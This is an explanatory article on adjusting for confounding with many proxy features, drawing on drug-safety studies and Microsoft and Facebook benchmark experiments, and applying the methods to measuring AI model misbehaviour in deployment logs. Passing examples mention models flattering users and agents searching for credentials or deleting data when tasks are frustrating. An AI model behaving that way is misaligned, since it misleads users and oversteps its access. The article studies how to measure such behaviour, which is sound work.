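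In one of the 2009 examples, 13.3% of patients starting the newer of two kinds of painkiller had already been taking warfarin, a blood thinner, compared with 6.5% of those starting the older kind. If warfarin doubles the risk of a serious bleed, the formula gives (0.133 × 1 + 1) / (0.065 × 1 + 1) = 1.06, so this imbalance alone would make the newer painkillers look 6% more dangerous. The algorithm ranks features by the absolute value of the logarithm of this number, which treats upward and downward bias alike. A feature that is equally common in both groups, or unrelated to the outcome, scores zero and ranks last.

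The formula scores each feature separately, which is fast but crude. A feature that is related to the outcome only because it accompanies another feature can still rank highly, although it adds nothing once the other feature is in the model. Wyss and colleagues' 2022 review describes newer methods that assess features jointly. Analysts also have to judge how many features to keep. *Transparency of high‐dimensional propensity score analyses* (Tazare, Wyss and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual choice of 200 or 500 as largely a convention.

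### Drugs whose effects are roughly known

Schneeweiss and colleagues tried the algorithm on three questions whose answers they thought they roughly knew. They first compared Cox-2 inhibitors, the newer painkillers, with older anti-inflammatory drugs in 49,653 patients aged 65 and over. Trials had shown that Cox-2 inhibitors cause fewer serious stomach and gut complications. They also compared deaths among 36,122 people starting either statins or glaucoma drugs, and looked for an effect of flu vaccination on hip fractures, where none is plausible. Tazare and colleagues later illustrated the method with British patients taking both clopidogrel and aspirin to prevent blood clots. Some of these patients also took drugs for stomach acid, which probably do not affect the risk of a heart attack.

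The table gives relative risks or hazard ratios, which compare how quickly the outcome occurs in each group. A ratio below 1 favours the first treatment named.

| Comparison and outcome | Unadjusted | Researchers' own features | With 500 proxies added (95% interval) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox-2 inhibitors or older painkillers: gut complications | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.88 (0.73–1.06) | Below 1 |
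| Statins or glaucoma drugs: death within a year | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.86 (0.76–0.98) | About 0.85 |
| Flu vaccine or none: hip fracture | 0.93 | Not reported | 1.02 (0.85–1.21) | 1 |
| Stomach-acid drugs or none: heart attack | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.00 (0.78–1.28) | 1 |

All four estimates moved in the expected direction. In the painkiller study, the algorithm also worked without the researchers' clinical knowledge, giving an estimate of 0.87 with only the demographic features and the 500 proxies. This is encouraging for model logs, because nobody yet has decades of knowledge about which of their features matter.

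The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the statin study, adjusting for age, sex, race and calendar year alone moved the estimate from 0.56 to 0.77, about three quarters of the total change on a logarithmic scale. The 500 proxies contributed about a sixth. The result also depended on how the researchers used the scores. When they weighted patients by their scores instead of sorting them into ten groups, the estimate was 0.64, much further from the trial results. The weighted estimate applies to patients who took statins and the grouped estimate to all patients, so both could in principle be right. But the gap between them is about four times as large as the improvement from adding the proxies.

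The trials don't provide an exact answer for these patients either, because they enrolled different people under different conditions. Schneeweiss and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no true gold standard. When researchers know only which way the estimate is expected to move, any method that moves it further that way looks better, even if the movement has another cause.

Adding proxies sometimes hardly changes the estimate. Karim, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of High‐Dimensional Proxy Data in Confounding Adjustment*, studied 19,360 people with multiple sclerosis in British Columbia. The unadjusted hazard ratio for death was 0.31 for people who took drugs for the disease compared with those who did not. Adjusting for five ordinary features, including age and other illnesses, raised it to 0.76. Adding proxies selected from a further 1,403 gave estimates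 between 0.77 and 0.81 in the main analyses. The researchers note that either little confounding remained after the first adjustment or the proxies failed to capture what remained. The second explanation remains plausible because the claims data did not record smoking, exercise or alcohol use. A developer whose estimate barely changes after adding hundreds of logged features would face the same ambiguity.

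### Adding doctors' notes

Doctors often record symptoms, severity and prognosis only in free text, which the original algorithm did not use. In *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment*, Wyss, Yang and colleagues (2025) linked Medicare claims to the electronic records of a large hospital network around Boston and extracted features from the notes of the preceding year. This is probably the closest medical counterpart to adjusting for the text of prompts.

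The researchers compared five ways of turning notes into features. The simplest recorded which single words and pairs of adjacent words appeared in a patient's notes. Another extracted clinical terms such as medical problems, drugs and allergies. The other three used embeddings, which are learned numerical representations of words or sentences. They did not label any notes by hand or try to interpret the features.

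They estimated the propensity scores with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. In the study of stomach-acid drugs, LASSO kept 806 of 35,634 candidate features when these included words and word pairs. Each patient's score came from a model fitted to the nine tenths of patients that did not include them, which limits the influence of chance patterns.

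The main analysis used matching weights. A patient who received the first treatment gets the weight min(e, 1 − e) / e, where e is the propensity score, and a patient who received the second gets min(e, 1 − e) / (1 − e). If e is 0.9, a patient on the first treatment counts for 0.11 and one on the second counts for 1. Under the more common inverse weighting, the second patient would count for 10, and a few such patients could dominate the result. Inverse weighting did not consistently balance the features in these studies. The disadvantage of matching weights is that they estimate the effect for patients who could plausibly have received either treatment, and this group changes with the features in the score.

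| | Stomach-acid drugs, high or low dose | ACE inhibitors or beta blockers | Anti-inflammatory painkillers or opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 26,056 | 26,861 | 16,990 |
| Outcome | Gut bleeding | High potassium or kidney injury | Kidney injury |
| Unadjusted hazard ratio | 2.77 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Researchers' own features | 1.80 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Claims codes added | 1.40 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Coded hospital records added | 1.43 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
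| Words and word pairs added | 1.38 (0.95–1.97) | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) | 0.81 (0.64–1.02) |
| Another text method instead | 1.40 to 1.54 | 0.96 to 1.01 | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Expected | 1 | Close to 1 | Above 1 |

For the treatment in the first study, trials suggest that the dose makes no difference to bleeding, and doctors probably gave higher doses to patients who had bled badly before. Adjustment removed about two thirds of the apparent effect on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all of that reduction came from the researchers' own features and the claims codes, which brought the ratio down to 1.40. Adding the words and word pairs barely moved the estimate but widened the 95% interval, which then included 1 for the first time. If the trials are right, about a third of the bias remained after adjustment for tens of thousands of candidate features.

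The blood-pressure study is hard to interpret because the paper gives the outcome as high potassium in the methods but as kidney injury in the results. ACE inhibitors can raise potassium, so if that was the outcome, a ratio close to 1 might mean that some confounding remained. Whichever outcome was used, the researchers' own features had already moved the estimate from 0.59 to 0.93, which left little room for the text to improve it.

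The painkiller study had the most discouraging result of the three. Anti-inflammatory drugs can injure the kidneys, so doctors often give opioids to people with kidney disease instead. This makes the anti-inflammatory drugs look protective in the raw comparison, and they still looked protective in every adjusted estimate. As in the flattery example, adjusting with proxies moved the estimate towards the expected answer, but the estimated effect was still in the wrong direction.

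Words and word pairs were the best text features overall, though not on every measure. They predicted treatment best in the stomach-acid study and tied with extracted clinical terms in the blood-pressure study. In the painkiller study, word embeddings from BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, predicted treatment better. Words and word pairs also gave the best balance across all the study's features, including those from the other text methods. But they made up more than half of the text features in the stomach-acid study, so the other methods were tested on many more features they had not used.

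For developers with prompt logs, this suggests starting with simple word features before trying anything more elaborate, and expecting only modest gains. Wyss and colleagues describe the effect of the text on their estimates as incremental, and they had a year of professional notes on each patient, whereas a log may contain only one short message.

### Features that increase the bias

Adjusting for an additional feature can increase the bias from confounders that are still hidden if the feature is instrument-like, meaning it is related to the outcome only through the treatment.

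Suppose an old model and a new one behave identically, flattering in 40% of answers to people who want reassurance and 10% of answers to everyone else. The true effect of replacing the old model with the new one is therefore zero. A random half of users have a new version of the app, and half of users want reassurance. The company sends most uses from the new app version to the new model, and it is also slightly more likely to choose the new model for people who want reassurance. The table describes 2,000 uses.

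| App version | User wants reassurance | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | 475 | 25 |
| New | No | 375 | 125 |
| Old | Yes | 125 | 375 |
| Old | No | 25 | 475 |

Overall, 60% of the new model's users want reassurance, compared with 40% of the old model's. The flattery rates are therefore 28% and 22%, so the raw comparison is wrong by 6 points. Adjusting for the app version almost doubles this bias, to 11.8 points. On the new version of the app, 56% of the new model's users want reassurance but only 17% of the old model's, which gives flattery rates of 26.8% and 15%. On the old version, the rates are 35% and 23.2%, the same difference.

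Before the adjustment, about half of the variation in who got which model came from the app version, which is unrelated to flattery. Comparing uses only within a version removes that harmless variation. The share due to the users' wish for reassurance, which the analyst cannot see, therefore rises from about 4% of the variation to about 8% of what remains, so the bias almost doubles.

If nothing were hidden, adjusting for the version would only make the estimate less precise. In this example, the analyst could do better by ignoring who got which model and comparing the two app versions. Chance decided who had which version, so half of the users on each want reassurance. Both versions therefore have a flattery rate of 25%, and the analyst correctly finds no effect.

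In step 2 of the algorithm, researchers remove suspicious codes by hand to prevent this problem. In the statin study, a glaucoma diagnosis almost determines that a patient is starting glaucoma drugs but should have little connection with their risk of dying, so Schneeweiss and colleagues excluded it. The Bross ranking alone would not reliably have excluded it. Suppose 5% of the people starting statins and 90% of those starting glaucoma drugs had the diagnosis, and that by chance deaths were 10% more common among people with it. The formula gives 1.005 / 1.09 = 0.92, a larger apparent bias than that of warfarin in the earlier example. The ranking also measures a feature's connection with the outcome without holding the treatment fixed, so if the treatment works, a feature that only predicts the treatment will appear to predict the outcome too.

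In their 2025 study, Wyss and colleagues ranked the features by correlation with treatment, examined those at the top, and excluded any that medical knowledge did not support as a risk factor for the outcome. This catches the strongest instruments, which harm the estimate most, but may miss weaker ones among thousands of words.

Tazare and colleagues describe an automatic screen that flags features with a strong connection to treatment (a log risk ratio above 1.5, or above 1.1 in a stricter version) and a weak one to the outcome (below 0.5). In their heart-attack example, the first version removed four of the 500 proxies and the stricter version removed nine. Both changed the hazard ratio from 1.00 to 1.06 and narrowed the interval. Tazare and colleagues consider this change too small to affect the conclusion, and they note that the confounding removed by including a doubtful feature often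 outweighs any bias it adds.

In model logs, the release date and the app version are the most likely instruments, but leaving either out of the adjustment could bias the estimate. People who update their apps promptly may use the model differently from those who don't, and an update may change the system instructions as well as the model. Dates also track school holidays and changes to the detectors that count misbehaviour. Whether these features are instruments or confounders depends on how the company ran the rollout, so an analyst should ask the engineers who ran it before deciding.

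### Checking the balance

After adjustment, researchers check whether the two groups are alike. They usually measure this with the standardised difference, which is the difference between the groups' averages for a feature divided by that feature's standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are acceptable. Before adjustment, the shares of warfarin users in the Cox-2 study (13.3% and 6.5%) differed by about 0.23 standard deviations.

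If this check fails, the adjustment has not balanced even the features it used. Passing is less informative, because a propensity score balances a hidden feature only as far as the features that go into the score predict it. In the first version of the flattery example, comparing uses with the same value of the proxy balanced the proxy perfectly, but the share of users who wanted reassurance still differed greatly between the two models.

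In Tazare and colleagues' data, weighting by ten conventional features reduced the average standardised difference in those features from 0.077 to 0.001. For the 250 highest-ranked proxies, which the weights had not used, the average fell only from 0.109 to 0.082. A researcher who checked only the ten features would have seen nearly perfect balance, although most of the imbalance in the proxies remained. Weights that also used 500 proxies reduced the average for those 250 to 0.014.

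The notes in the 2025 study allow a similar test. Scores based on claims and coded records balanced every feature they used to within 0.1, but left a large proportion of the text features outside that limit. Balancing the text features as well hardly changed the estimated effects. The remaining imbalance is not a measure of the remaining bias, because an imbalanced feature causes bias only if it is also related to the outcome, and many words in a doctor's notes are not.

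Developers can run this kind of test on their own logs by setting aside one group of features, such as account history, adjusting for all the others, and checking whether the reserved features become balanced too. If the reserved features remain unbalanced, developers have reason to doubt that the unrecorded context is balanced. Passing the test is only mildly reassuring, because the unrecorded context may be harder to predict than anything in the log.

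### Many proxies and few bad outcomes

Serious misbehaviour is rare, which makes proxy adjustment harder. Researchers can still estimate the propensity score, because it predicts the treatment and most comparisons have plenty of patients on both treatments. Steps that use the outcome, such as ranking the features, are less reliable. With only a few bad outcomes, the ranking may miss an important confounder by chance or give a high rank to a feature unrelated to the outcome.

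Rassen and colleagues measured the problem by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from four drug studies and comparing the results with those from the full data. Samples with more than 50 bad outcomes among patients on the study drug gave similar estimates to the full data. With 25 to 50, two changes helped. The first was adding 0.1 to every count in the ranking calculation, so that ratios could be computed even when a count was zero. The second was ranking features only by their connection with treatment, although this makes instrument-like features more likely to get in. In most of the studies, keeping more than about 300 features made little difference. Agreement with the full data shows only that the estimates are stable, since the full-data estimates may be biased too.

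GPT-6 Astra's 34 severe flags in OpenAI's Codex replay were near the lower end of this range. At that rate, a developer would need about 80,000 tasks from the new model to collect 50 flags.

Two simulation studies compared ways of estimating the effect once the proxies are available. Both used the records of 7,585 participants in a US health survey, kept the real relationships among the participants' features, and simulated outcomes with a true effect of zero. Karim and Lei (2025), in *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators*, found that leaving out the proxies was by far the worst choice. When the outcome affected 30% of people, estimates without proxies were off by more than 7 percentage points, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 6% of the time. When the outcome affected 5%, the estimates were off by more than 3 points, and the intervals contained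 the true value about 35% of the time.

Simple methods with proxies, including the original algorithm and LASSO, had errors of at most half a percentage point for the common outcome, and their intervals contained the truth about 97% of the time. More flexible machine learning did not help. Adding XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reduced that 97% to 71% for one family of doubly robust estimators and to 15% for methods that used machine learning only for the propensity score. The estimates were often still close to the truth, but the intervals were far too narrow, so a developer using such a method could confidently report a finding that is only noise.

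In *Which Regularized Propensity-Score and Doubly Robust Methods Are Best Calibrated*, Karim and Hu (2026) tested ten combinations of feature selection and estimation on simulated datasets of 4,500 people each. For five of these combinations, the table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value when about 9% of people received the treatment and when about 9% had the outcome.

| Method | Rare treatment | Rare outcome | Computing time |
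|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO selection with inverse weighting | 98% | 99% | Under 1 second |
| LASSO selection with a doubly robust estimator | 92% | 92% | 5 seconds |
| Outcome-adaptive LASSO with inverse weighting | 95% | 95% | 2.2 hours |
| Group LASSO with a doubly robust estimator | 94% | 94% | 7.3 hours |
| Highly adaptive LASSO with a doubly robust estimator | 94% | 95% | 7 minutes |

Outcome-adaptive LASSO penalises features less if they predict the outcome, so it tends to keep confounders and drop instruments. Group LASSO selects features for the treatment and outcome models together, and highly adaptive LASSO allows more flexible relationships between features and outcomes. When the treatment was rare, plain LASSO with inverse weighting had the largest bias, about half a percentage point, but its intervals were conservative. When the outcome was rare, all ten methods had negligible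 bias and differed mainly in the width of their intervals.

For a developer studying a rare failure, the highly adaptive LASSO with a doubly robust estimator seems a sensible first choice, with a plain weighted analysis as a check. If the two disagree substantially, there are probably too few data for either to be reliable. Wyss and colleagues warn in their 2022 review that with rare events the results can depend heavily on how many proxies the analyst keeps, so it is also worth repeating the analysis with, for example, 100, 250 and 500 proxies.

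These simulations were easier than real logs in two respects. Their "rare" outcomes affected 5% to 9% of people, roughly a hundred times the rate of severe flags in the Codex replay. The hidden illness was also a simple count of 94 recorded proxies, and the methods that used proxies had access to all of them. The simulations therefore compare estimators when the proxies are good enough, but a developer can't use them to determine whether the features in a particular log are good enough.

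A developer with very few examples of severe failures could rank the features using a milder, more common failure instead. Milder misbehaviour was common enough in the Codex replay to rank hundreds of features reliably. The substitution would work only if the same contexts encourage both kinds of failure. An agent that searches for credentials when a task is frustrating may also delete data in that situation, but the developer would need some evidence of that before relying on the ranking.

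## Software and advertising experiments with a known answer

The drug researchers knew the right answer only roughly, but technology companies can get much closer to it. They can run an experiment and, over the same weeks, take the same measurements on similar users who were not randomized. An analyst estimates the effect from the non-randomized users alone and compares the estimate with the experiment's result. Economists have made such comparisons since 1986, when LaLonde used a job training programme. Microsoft and Facebook have since supplied the data for much larger comparisons.

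### A Windows feature released in two ways

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Justin Young and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft study a new Windows feature. They conceal what it is so that they can publish the data. By December 2022, users had been able to switch the feature on in their settings for some months, though few had. For two weeks that month, Microsoft switched it on for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices that did not have it yet, and the rest of those devices could not get it. Over the same two weeks, Microsoft recorded 445,286 similar devices whose users could choose whether to have the feature, and users had switched it on for 4.5% of them.

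The study has two outcomes. The "targeted" outcome is a yes-or-no measure of device performance that the feature was designed to change. The "general" outcome is a continuous performance measure that the feature changed as a side effect. Young and Dillon do not reveal whether higher values are better.

To adjust for differences between users, they had 40 columns of data on time spent on the device and in each browser, past engagement, region, main type of use (such as gaming or work), manufacturer and hardware. They had no earlier measurements of either outcome. People who chose the feature were heavier users, averaging 54 hours on the device over two weeks, compared with 38 hours for everyone else, and 69% of their devices counted as "highly engaged", compared with 45%.

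One of these features, the usage totals, may be unsafe to adjust for. In the paper's text, the totals cover the weeks before the study, but in its list of variables they cover "the 2-week period". If that means the two weeks of the study, usage is a post-treatment feature, since the new software feature could have changed how long people used their devices.

### The doubly robust estimator

Young and Dillon compared five estimators: linear regression, separate outcome models for devices with and without the feature, weighting by the propensity score, matching on it, and a doubly robust estimator, which they prefer. With A = 1 for a device that has the feature, the doubly robust estimate is

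τ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ μ̂(1, Xᵢ) − μ̂(0, Xᵢ) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − μ̂(Aᵢ, Xᵢ)) ],

wᵢ = Aᵢ / ê(Xᵢ) − (1 − Aᵢ) / (1 − ê(Xᵢ)).

The sum runs over all N devices, and a hat marks anything estimated from data. Its parts are:

- μ̂(1, Xᵢ) and μ̂(0, Xᵢ), the outcomes that a statistical model predicts for device i with and without the feature. Their difference is the model's estimate of the effect on that device.
- Yᵢ − μ̂(Aᵢ, Xᵢ), the error in the prediction for the version that the device actually had.
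- wᵢ, a weight based on the estimated propensity score ê. A device that had the feature despite only a 5% chance of having it gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, because it has to represent 20 similar devices, of which 19 lack the feature.

The weighted errors correct the outcome model. Suppose a log holds 1,000 similar requests to a chatbot, of which the new model answered 200, flattering the user in 25% of them. The correct propensity score is 0.2. If the outcome model wrongly predicts 30% flattery for the new model, its errors on those 200 answers average −5 points. Each error has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the correction is 200 × 5 × (−5) / 1,000 = −5 points, which brings the estimate back to 25%. If only the propensity score is wrong, the errors average zero, so their weights don't matter. If the outcome model predicts 30% and the propensity score is wrongly set to 0.4, the correction is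 only −2.5 points and the estimate is 27.5%. The estimate therefore needs only one of the two models to be right, but missing context can still bias it.

Flexible machine learning models can undermine the correction by memorising the data. A model fitted to device i's outcome may predict it almost perfectly, leaving almost no error to correct with, even though the model would do badly on a new device. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst randomly splits the devices into several parts, then makes predictions for each part using outcome and propensity models fitted only on the other parts. Because the result depends slightly on the random split, Young and Dillon averaged 50 versions of each model.

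### Trimming and the general outcome

Rare treatments can give some devices extreme weights, which trimming prevents by removing devices of those kinds. Young and Dillon chose cut-offs by minimising the variance of the estimate, and kept only devices with propensity scores between 0.026 and 0.974. This removed 32% of the observational sample (33% of the devices without the feature and 8% of those with it). Most of the removed devices had users who were very unlikely to switch the feature on.

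They trimmed the experimental sample with the same propensity model, so both estimates cover the same kinds of device. The table shows the estimated effects on the general outcome, with standard errors in brackets.

| | All devices | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Users chose: raw comparison | 1.208 (0.057) | 0.552 (0.061) |
| Users chose: doubly robust | 0.247 (0.061) | 0.206 (0.056) |
| Experiment: raw comparison | 0.433 (0.065) | 0.309 (0.082) |
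| Experiment: doubly robust | 0.205 (0.059) | 0.210 (0.077) |

After trimming, the doubly robust estimate from users who chose was 0.206, almost identical to the 0.210 from the experiment. The 95% intervals of all five estimators then contained the experimental estimate, whereas without trimming only the doubly robust estimator's interval did. Trimming cut the gap between the raw comparison and the adjusted experiment from about 1.00 to 0.34, before any adjustment for the remaining differences.

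The near-perfect match is partly luck. Given the standard errors, the results are compatible with a remaining bias of up to about 0.19 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the effect itself. Adjustment did remove a good part of the raw bias.

The experimental answer is also less certain than it looks, because Young and Dillon adjusted the experiment with the same features. In a properly randomised experiment, this adjustment should barely change the estimate, but here it lowered it from 0.433 to 0.205 across all devices. The groups were less similar than randomisation should have made them. Among devices that Microsoft gave the feature, 49.5% were highly engaged, compared with 44.9% of the rest. With more than 11,000 devices in the smaller group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about one percentage point. The feature can't have caused the gap, since the engagement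 label describes past use. Perhaps devices had to be in use to receive the feature, which would favour heavy users. Young and Dillon consider the groups balanced because nearly all the standardised differences are below the usual limit of 0.1, but that limit is too lenient for an experiment of this size. If the raw experiment is the better benchmark, the trimmed estimate of 0.206 is still within the margin of error of 0.309 but no longer matches it closely.

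### The cost of badly tuned models

The choice of prediction model mattered as much as the choice of features. Tuning a machine learning model means trying different values for the settings that control how closely it follows the data, such as the depth of a decision tree, and keeping those that predict best on data the model has not seen. Young and Dillon ran the doubly robust estimator with nine kinds of outcome and propensity models and found that models that predicted better generally gave estimates closer to the experimental result.

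The best models were tuned boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They explained about 13% of the variation in the general outcome. A barely tuned neural network explained 3% to 4% and predicted who had the feature no better than chance. Adjusting with the models that predicted worst gave an estimate no closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison. A random forest with default settings gave an even worse estimate, −55 with a standard error of 84, because its propensity scores produced enormous weights. Ordinary linear and logistic regression predicted better than any of these badly tuned models.

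Developers can apply this lesson without an experiment, because they can always measure how well a model predicts new data. In smaller samples, good tuning and trimming may not be enough. Young and Dillon applied their procedure to LaLonde's job training data, where the experiment found a gain of about $1,800 in earnings. Estimates using one comparison group were between $1,100 and $2,400. With the other, matching produced an estimated loss of about $1,300, while three other methods produced estimated gains of about $1,000 with wide margins of error.

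### The targeted outcome

Every method failed for the outcome that the feature was meant to change. Using data from users who chose whether to have the feature, Young and Dillon estimated that it lowered the probability of this outcome by 54%, whereas the experiment gave 43%. (Percentages and percentage points are nearly the same here because almost all devices without the feature had the outcome.) Among devices whose users had chosen the feature, 45.4% had the outcome, compared with 98.6% of the others. This raw comparison also gives a reduction of about 54%, so adjusting for 40 covariates removed almost none of the bias.

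Young and Dillon suspect that at least one important confounder is missing. Microsoft's product team had collected a standard set of variables that it uses in many analyses. These variables plausibly cover what drives general performance but not what drives this particular measure. Among devices with the feature, the best model predicted the targeted outcome with an AUC of 0.54. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random device with the outcome higher than a random device without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

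With an AUC this low, the features could not have removed much confounding, because a feature has to predict the outcome to remove confounding. The low AUC does not show that confounding exists, since an outcome that depended only on chance would be just as hard to predict, and the raw comparison would then be unbiased.

Some of the gap may have other causes. If the feature also lowered the outcome by 43 points for the people who chose it, about 88% of them would have had the outcome without it, compared with nearly 99% of other users. That is possible, but the feature may have had a larger effect on people who wanted it than on those who didn't ask for it. People who chose it could also have had it for months, and the study counted them only if they kept it on, whereas the devices in the experiment had it for two weeks. In either case, the 54% could be roughly right, but only for people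 who chose the feature. A developer faces the same ambiguity when customers switch to a new model voluntarily, since those who expect to benefit most are likely to switch first.

The biased estimates were still useful for comparing groups of users. Young and Dillon used the experiment to divide devices into groups by hardware, manufacturer and usage, and the analysis of users who chose for themselves ranked the effects in these groups in the same order as the experiment did. Its estimates of the size of the effects were less reliable. For the group with the smallest effect, it estimated a fall of 41 points, compared with 23 in the experiment.

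### Why the wrong estimate looked robust

Without an experiment, an analyst would probably check both estimates with a sensitivity analysis. Young and Dillon used the one that Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived for flexible models. It limits how far a hidden confounder U could have moved the estimate:

|τ_S − τ| ≤ |ρ| C_Y C_D S.

Here τ is the true effect and τ_S is what the analyst would get from unlimited data while adjusting only for the recorded features X. The bias can be no larger than the product of four quantities:

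- C_Y measures how much U would improve predictions of the outcome. Its square is the share of the remaining variation in Y that U explains, once A and X are known.
- C_D measures how much U would sharpen the prediction of who gets the treatment. For an average effect, its square is the proportional increase in the average of 1/[e(1 − e)] when U joins the features in the propensity score e.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors that leaving out U causes in the outcome predictions and in the weights. A confounder can be strongly related to both treatment and outcome and still cause no bias if these errors are unrelated.
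- S sets the scale, and the analyst can calculate it from the log. It is the square root of the average squared error in predicting Y, multiplied by the average of 1/[e(1 − e)].

As Chernozhukov and colleagues explain, recorded features that predict the outcome reduce S and therefore the possible bias, while features that predict only the treatment increase both. This is another argument against adjusting for instrument-like features.

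The usual summary is the robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that U would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. Assuming ρ = 0.5, it was 1.3% for the general outcome and 74.8% for the targeted one. The estimate for the general outcome matched the experiment and the estimate for the targeted outcome was wrong by 11 points, although an analyst would conclude from the robustness values that the first was fragile and the second very safe.

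The robustness value depends mainly on how large the estimated effect is relative to the unexplained variation. The effect on the general outcome was only about 0.03 standard deviations, and the features left 87% of the variation unexplained, so even a weak confounder could cancel it. The estimated effect on the targeted outcome was 4.5 standard deviations. Only an extremely strong confounder could reduce that effect to zero, but a much weaker one could change it from 43% to 54%. By back-calculation from the published figures, a confounder with ρ = 0.5 would need to explain about a quarter of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to cause the whole error.

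A quarter is still a lot, and analysts using the usual plausibility check would have ruled it out. They compare the hypothetical confounder with the recorded feature that most strongly influences the general outcome, which in this study was total device usage. Young and Dillon calculated that a hidden confounder of the same strength would move the targeted estimate by only about one point, a tenth of the actual error. The comparison assumes that the missing context is no more important than the recorded context, which is doubtful when the company chose its features for other purposes.

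The analysis was right about what it tested, because the feature does greatly reduce the targeted outcome. Young and Dillon recommend also testing against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the treatment. If a training change is worth its side effects only when it cuts flattery by half, the developer should ask how strong a confounder would have to be to bring the estimate below a 50% reduction.

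### Sharing links on Facebook

Facebook's logs contain far more about each user than the 40 columns in the Windows study. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used these logs to measure how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Friends tend to have similar interests, so someone whose friend shares a link might have shared it anyway.

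In the experiment, Facebook randomly selected a small percentage of user-link pairs and hid the friend's post from the user. People shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw the post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it. Seeing the post therefore made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group with 677 million nonrandomized combinations in which the user had not been exposed to a friend's post about the link. They estimated a separate propensity score model for each website, sorted the combinations into many groups with similar scores, and compared sharing within each group. The table shows how the estimate changed with the features they used.

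| Features used for adjustment | Sharing after exposure, times as likely | Share of bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | – |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 28% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 39% |
| Past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 13.1 | 71% |
| Age, gender, activity and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 91% |
| All of the above | 7.4 | 97% |
| Experiment | 6.8 | |

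The most useful feature by far was how many links from the same website the person had shared in the previous six months. Thousands of counts for other websites could not fully replace it. With all the features included, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's result. The journal version, Eckles and Bakshy (2021), reports slightly smaller samples and almost the same reductions in bias.

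The method failed for websites that few people had shared before. For the least popular fifth of websites, all the adjusted estimates were about equally biased, because the count of past sharing was zero for nearly everyone. More than 58% of the exposures came from the most popular tenth, so the good overall result mainly reflects behaviour with a long record. For a developer, the equivalent feature would be how often the same account's conversations had shown the behaviour before the new model arrived. That might work well for flattery, but it would not work for misbehaviour that first appears with the new model.

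### Advertising on Facebook

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used even more features and got much worse results. It analysed 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020, typically with about 7 million users. Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, who might see the advertisement, or a control group, who could not. In the typical experiment, 77% of the test group saw it at least once. Dividing the difference in average outcomes between the groups by the share of the test group who saw the advertisement gives its average effect on those who saw it.

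To imitate a company that had not run an experiment, the researchers then ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including demographics, recent activity, stated interests and up to a month of earlier dealings with the advertiser. They also had Facebook's own prediction of how likely each person was to respond. They used deep learning in two methods, grouping by propensity score and a doubly robust estimator with cross-fitting.

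The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of an action among those who saw it.

| Action | Experiment | Doubly robust | Propensity score groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The doubly robust estimate differed significantly from the experimental result in 75% of the 1,673 combinations of experiment and action. It improved on the raw comparison in about four fifths of cases, but removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42%, depending on the type of action. Some estimates were too low, so an advertiser can't correct them by scaling them all down.

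Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistical methods. Each time a user opens Facebook, an auction decides which advertisements to show, using predictions that the system keeps updating. Facebook did not keep the details of each auction for later analysis, and most of the features in the study dated from the Sunday before the campaign. If someone started looking for a sofa on Wednesday, Facebook could show them more furniture advertisements in response, but the analyst would still have Sunday's data, which showed no interest in sofas.

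### Why the two Facebook studies disagree

The size of the effects explains part of the difference. The best adjusted analysis of link sharing estimated that 0.0175% of people would have shared the link without seeing the post, while the experiment showed 0.0192%. The estimate was 9% too low, which hardly matters when the true effect is a 6.8-fold increase. If an analyst made the same 9% error for an advertisement with a true lift of 5%, the estimated lift would be 15%, three times the true value. A true lift of 29% would be estimated as 41%.

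The same adjustment can therefore be accurate enough to measure a large effect but not a small one. A 9% error of this kind would barely affect a finding that a training update had cut undesired answers by 65%, but it could hide a 5% improvement or produce a false one. Many training changes probably have effects closer to 5%.

Effect size does not explain the whole difference, because the advertising estimates were off by more than this. Judging roughly from the medians, the doubly robust estimate of how often people would have acted without the advertisement was about 15% too low for late actions and 30% too low for early ones. The rest of the difference probably comes from how people came to receive the treatment. Friends' posts reach people largely because of lasting shared interests, which six months of past sharing captures well. The advertising system targets people who are likely to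 act soon, using newer and more detailed information than the analyst has. Both methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, which Gordon and colleagues suspect involve more of this selection.

Adjustment failed for the advertisements even though the models predicted well. The typical propensity model had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 in the Windows study, where adjustment worked for the general outcome. The typical model of users' actions had an AUC of 0.79, and Gordon and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this figure and the accuracy of the final estimate. Predictive accuracy helps an analyst choose between models for the same data, as Young and Dillon found, but it is a poor guide to whether the data contain enough context.

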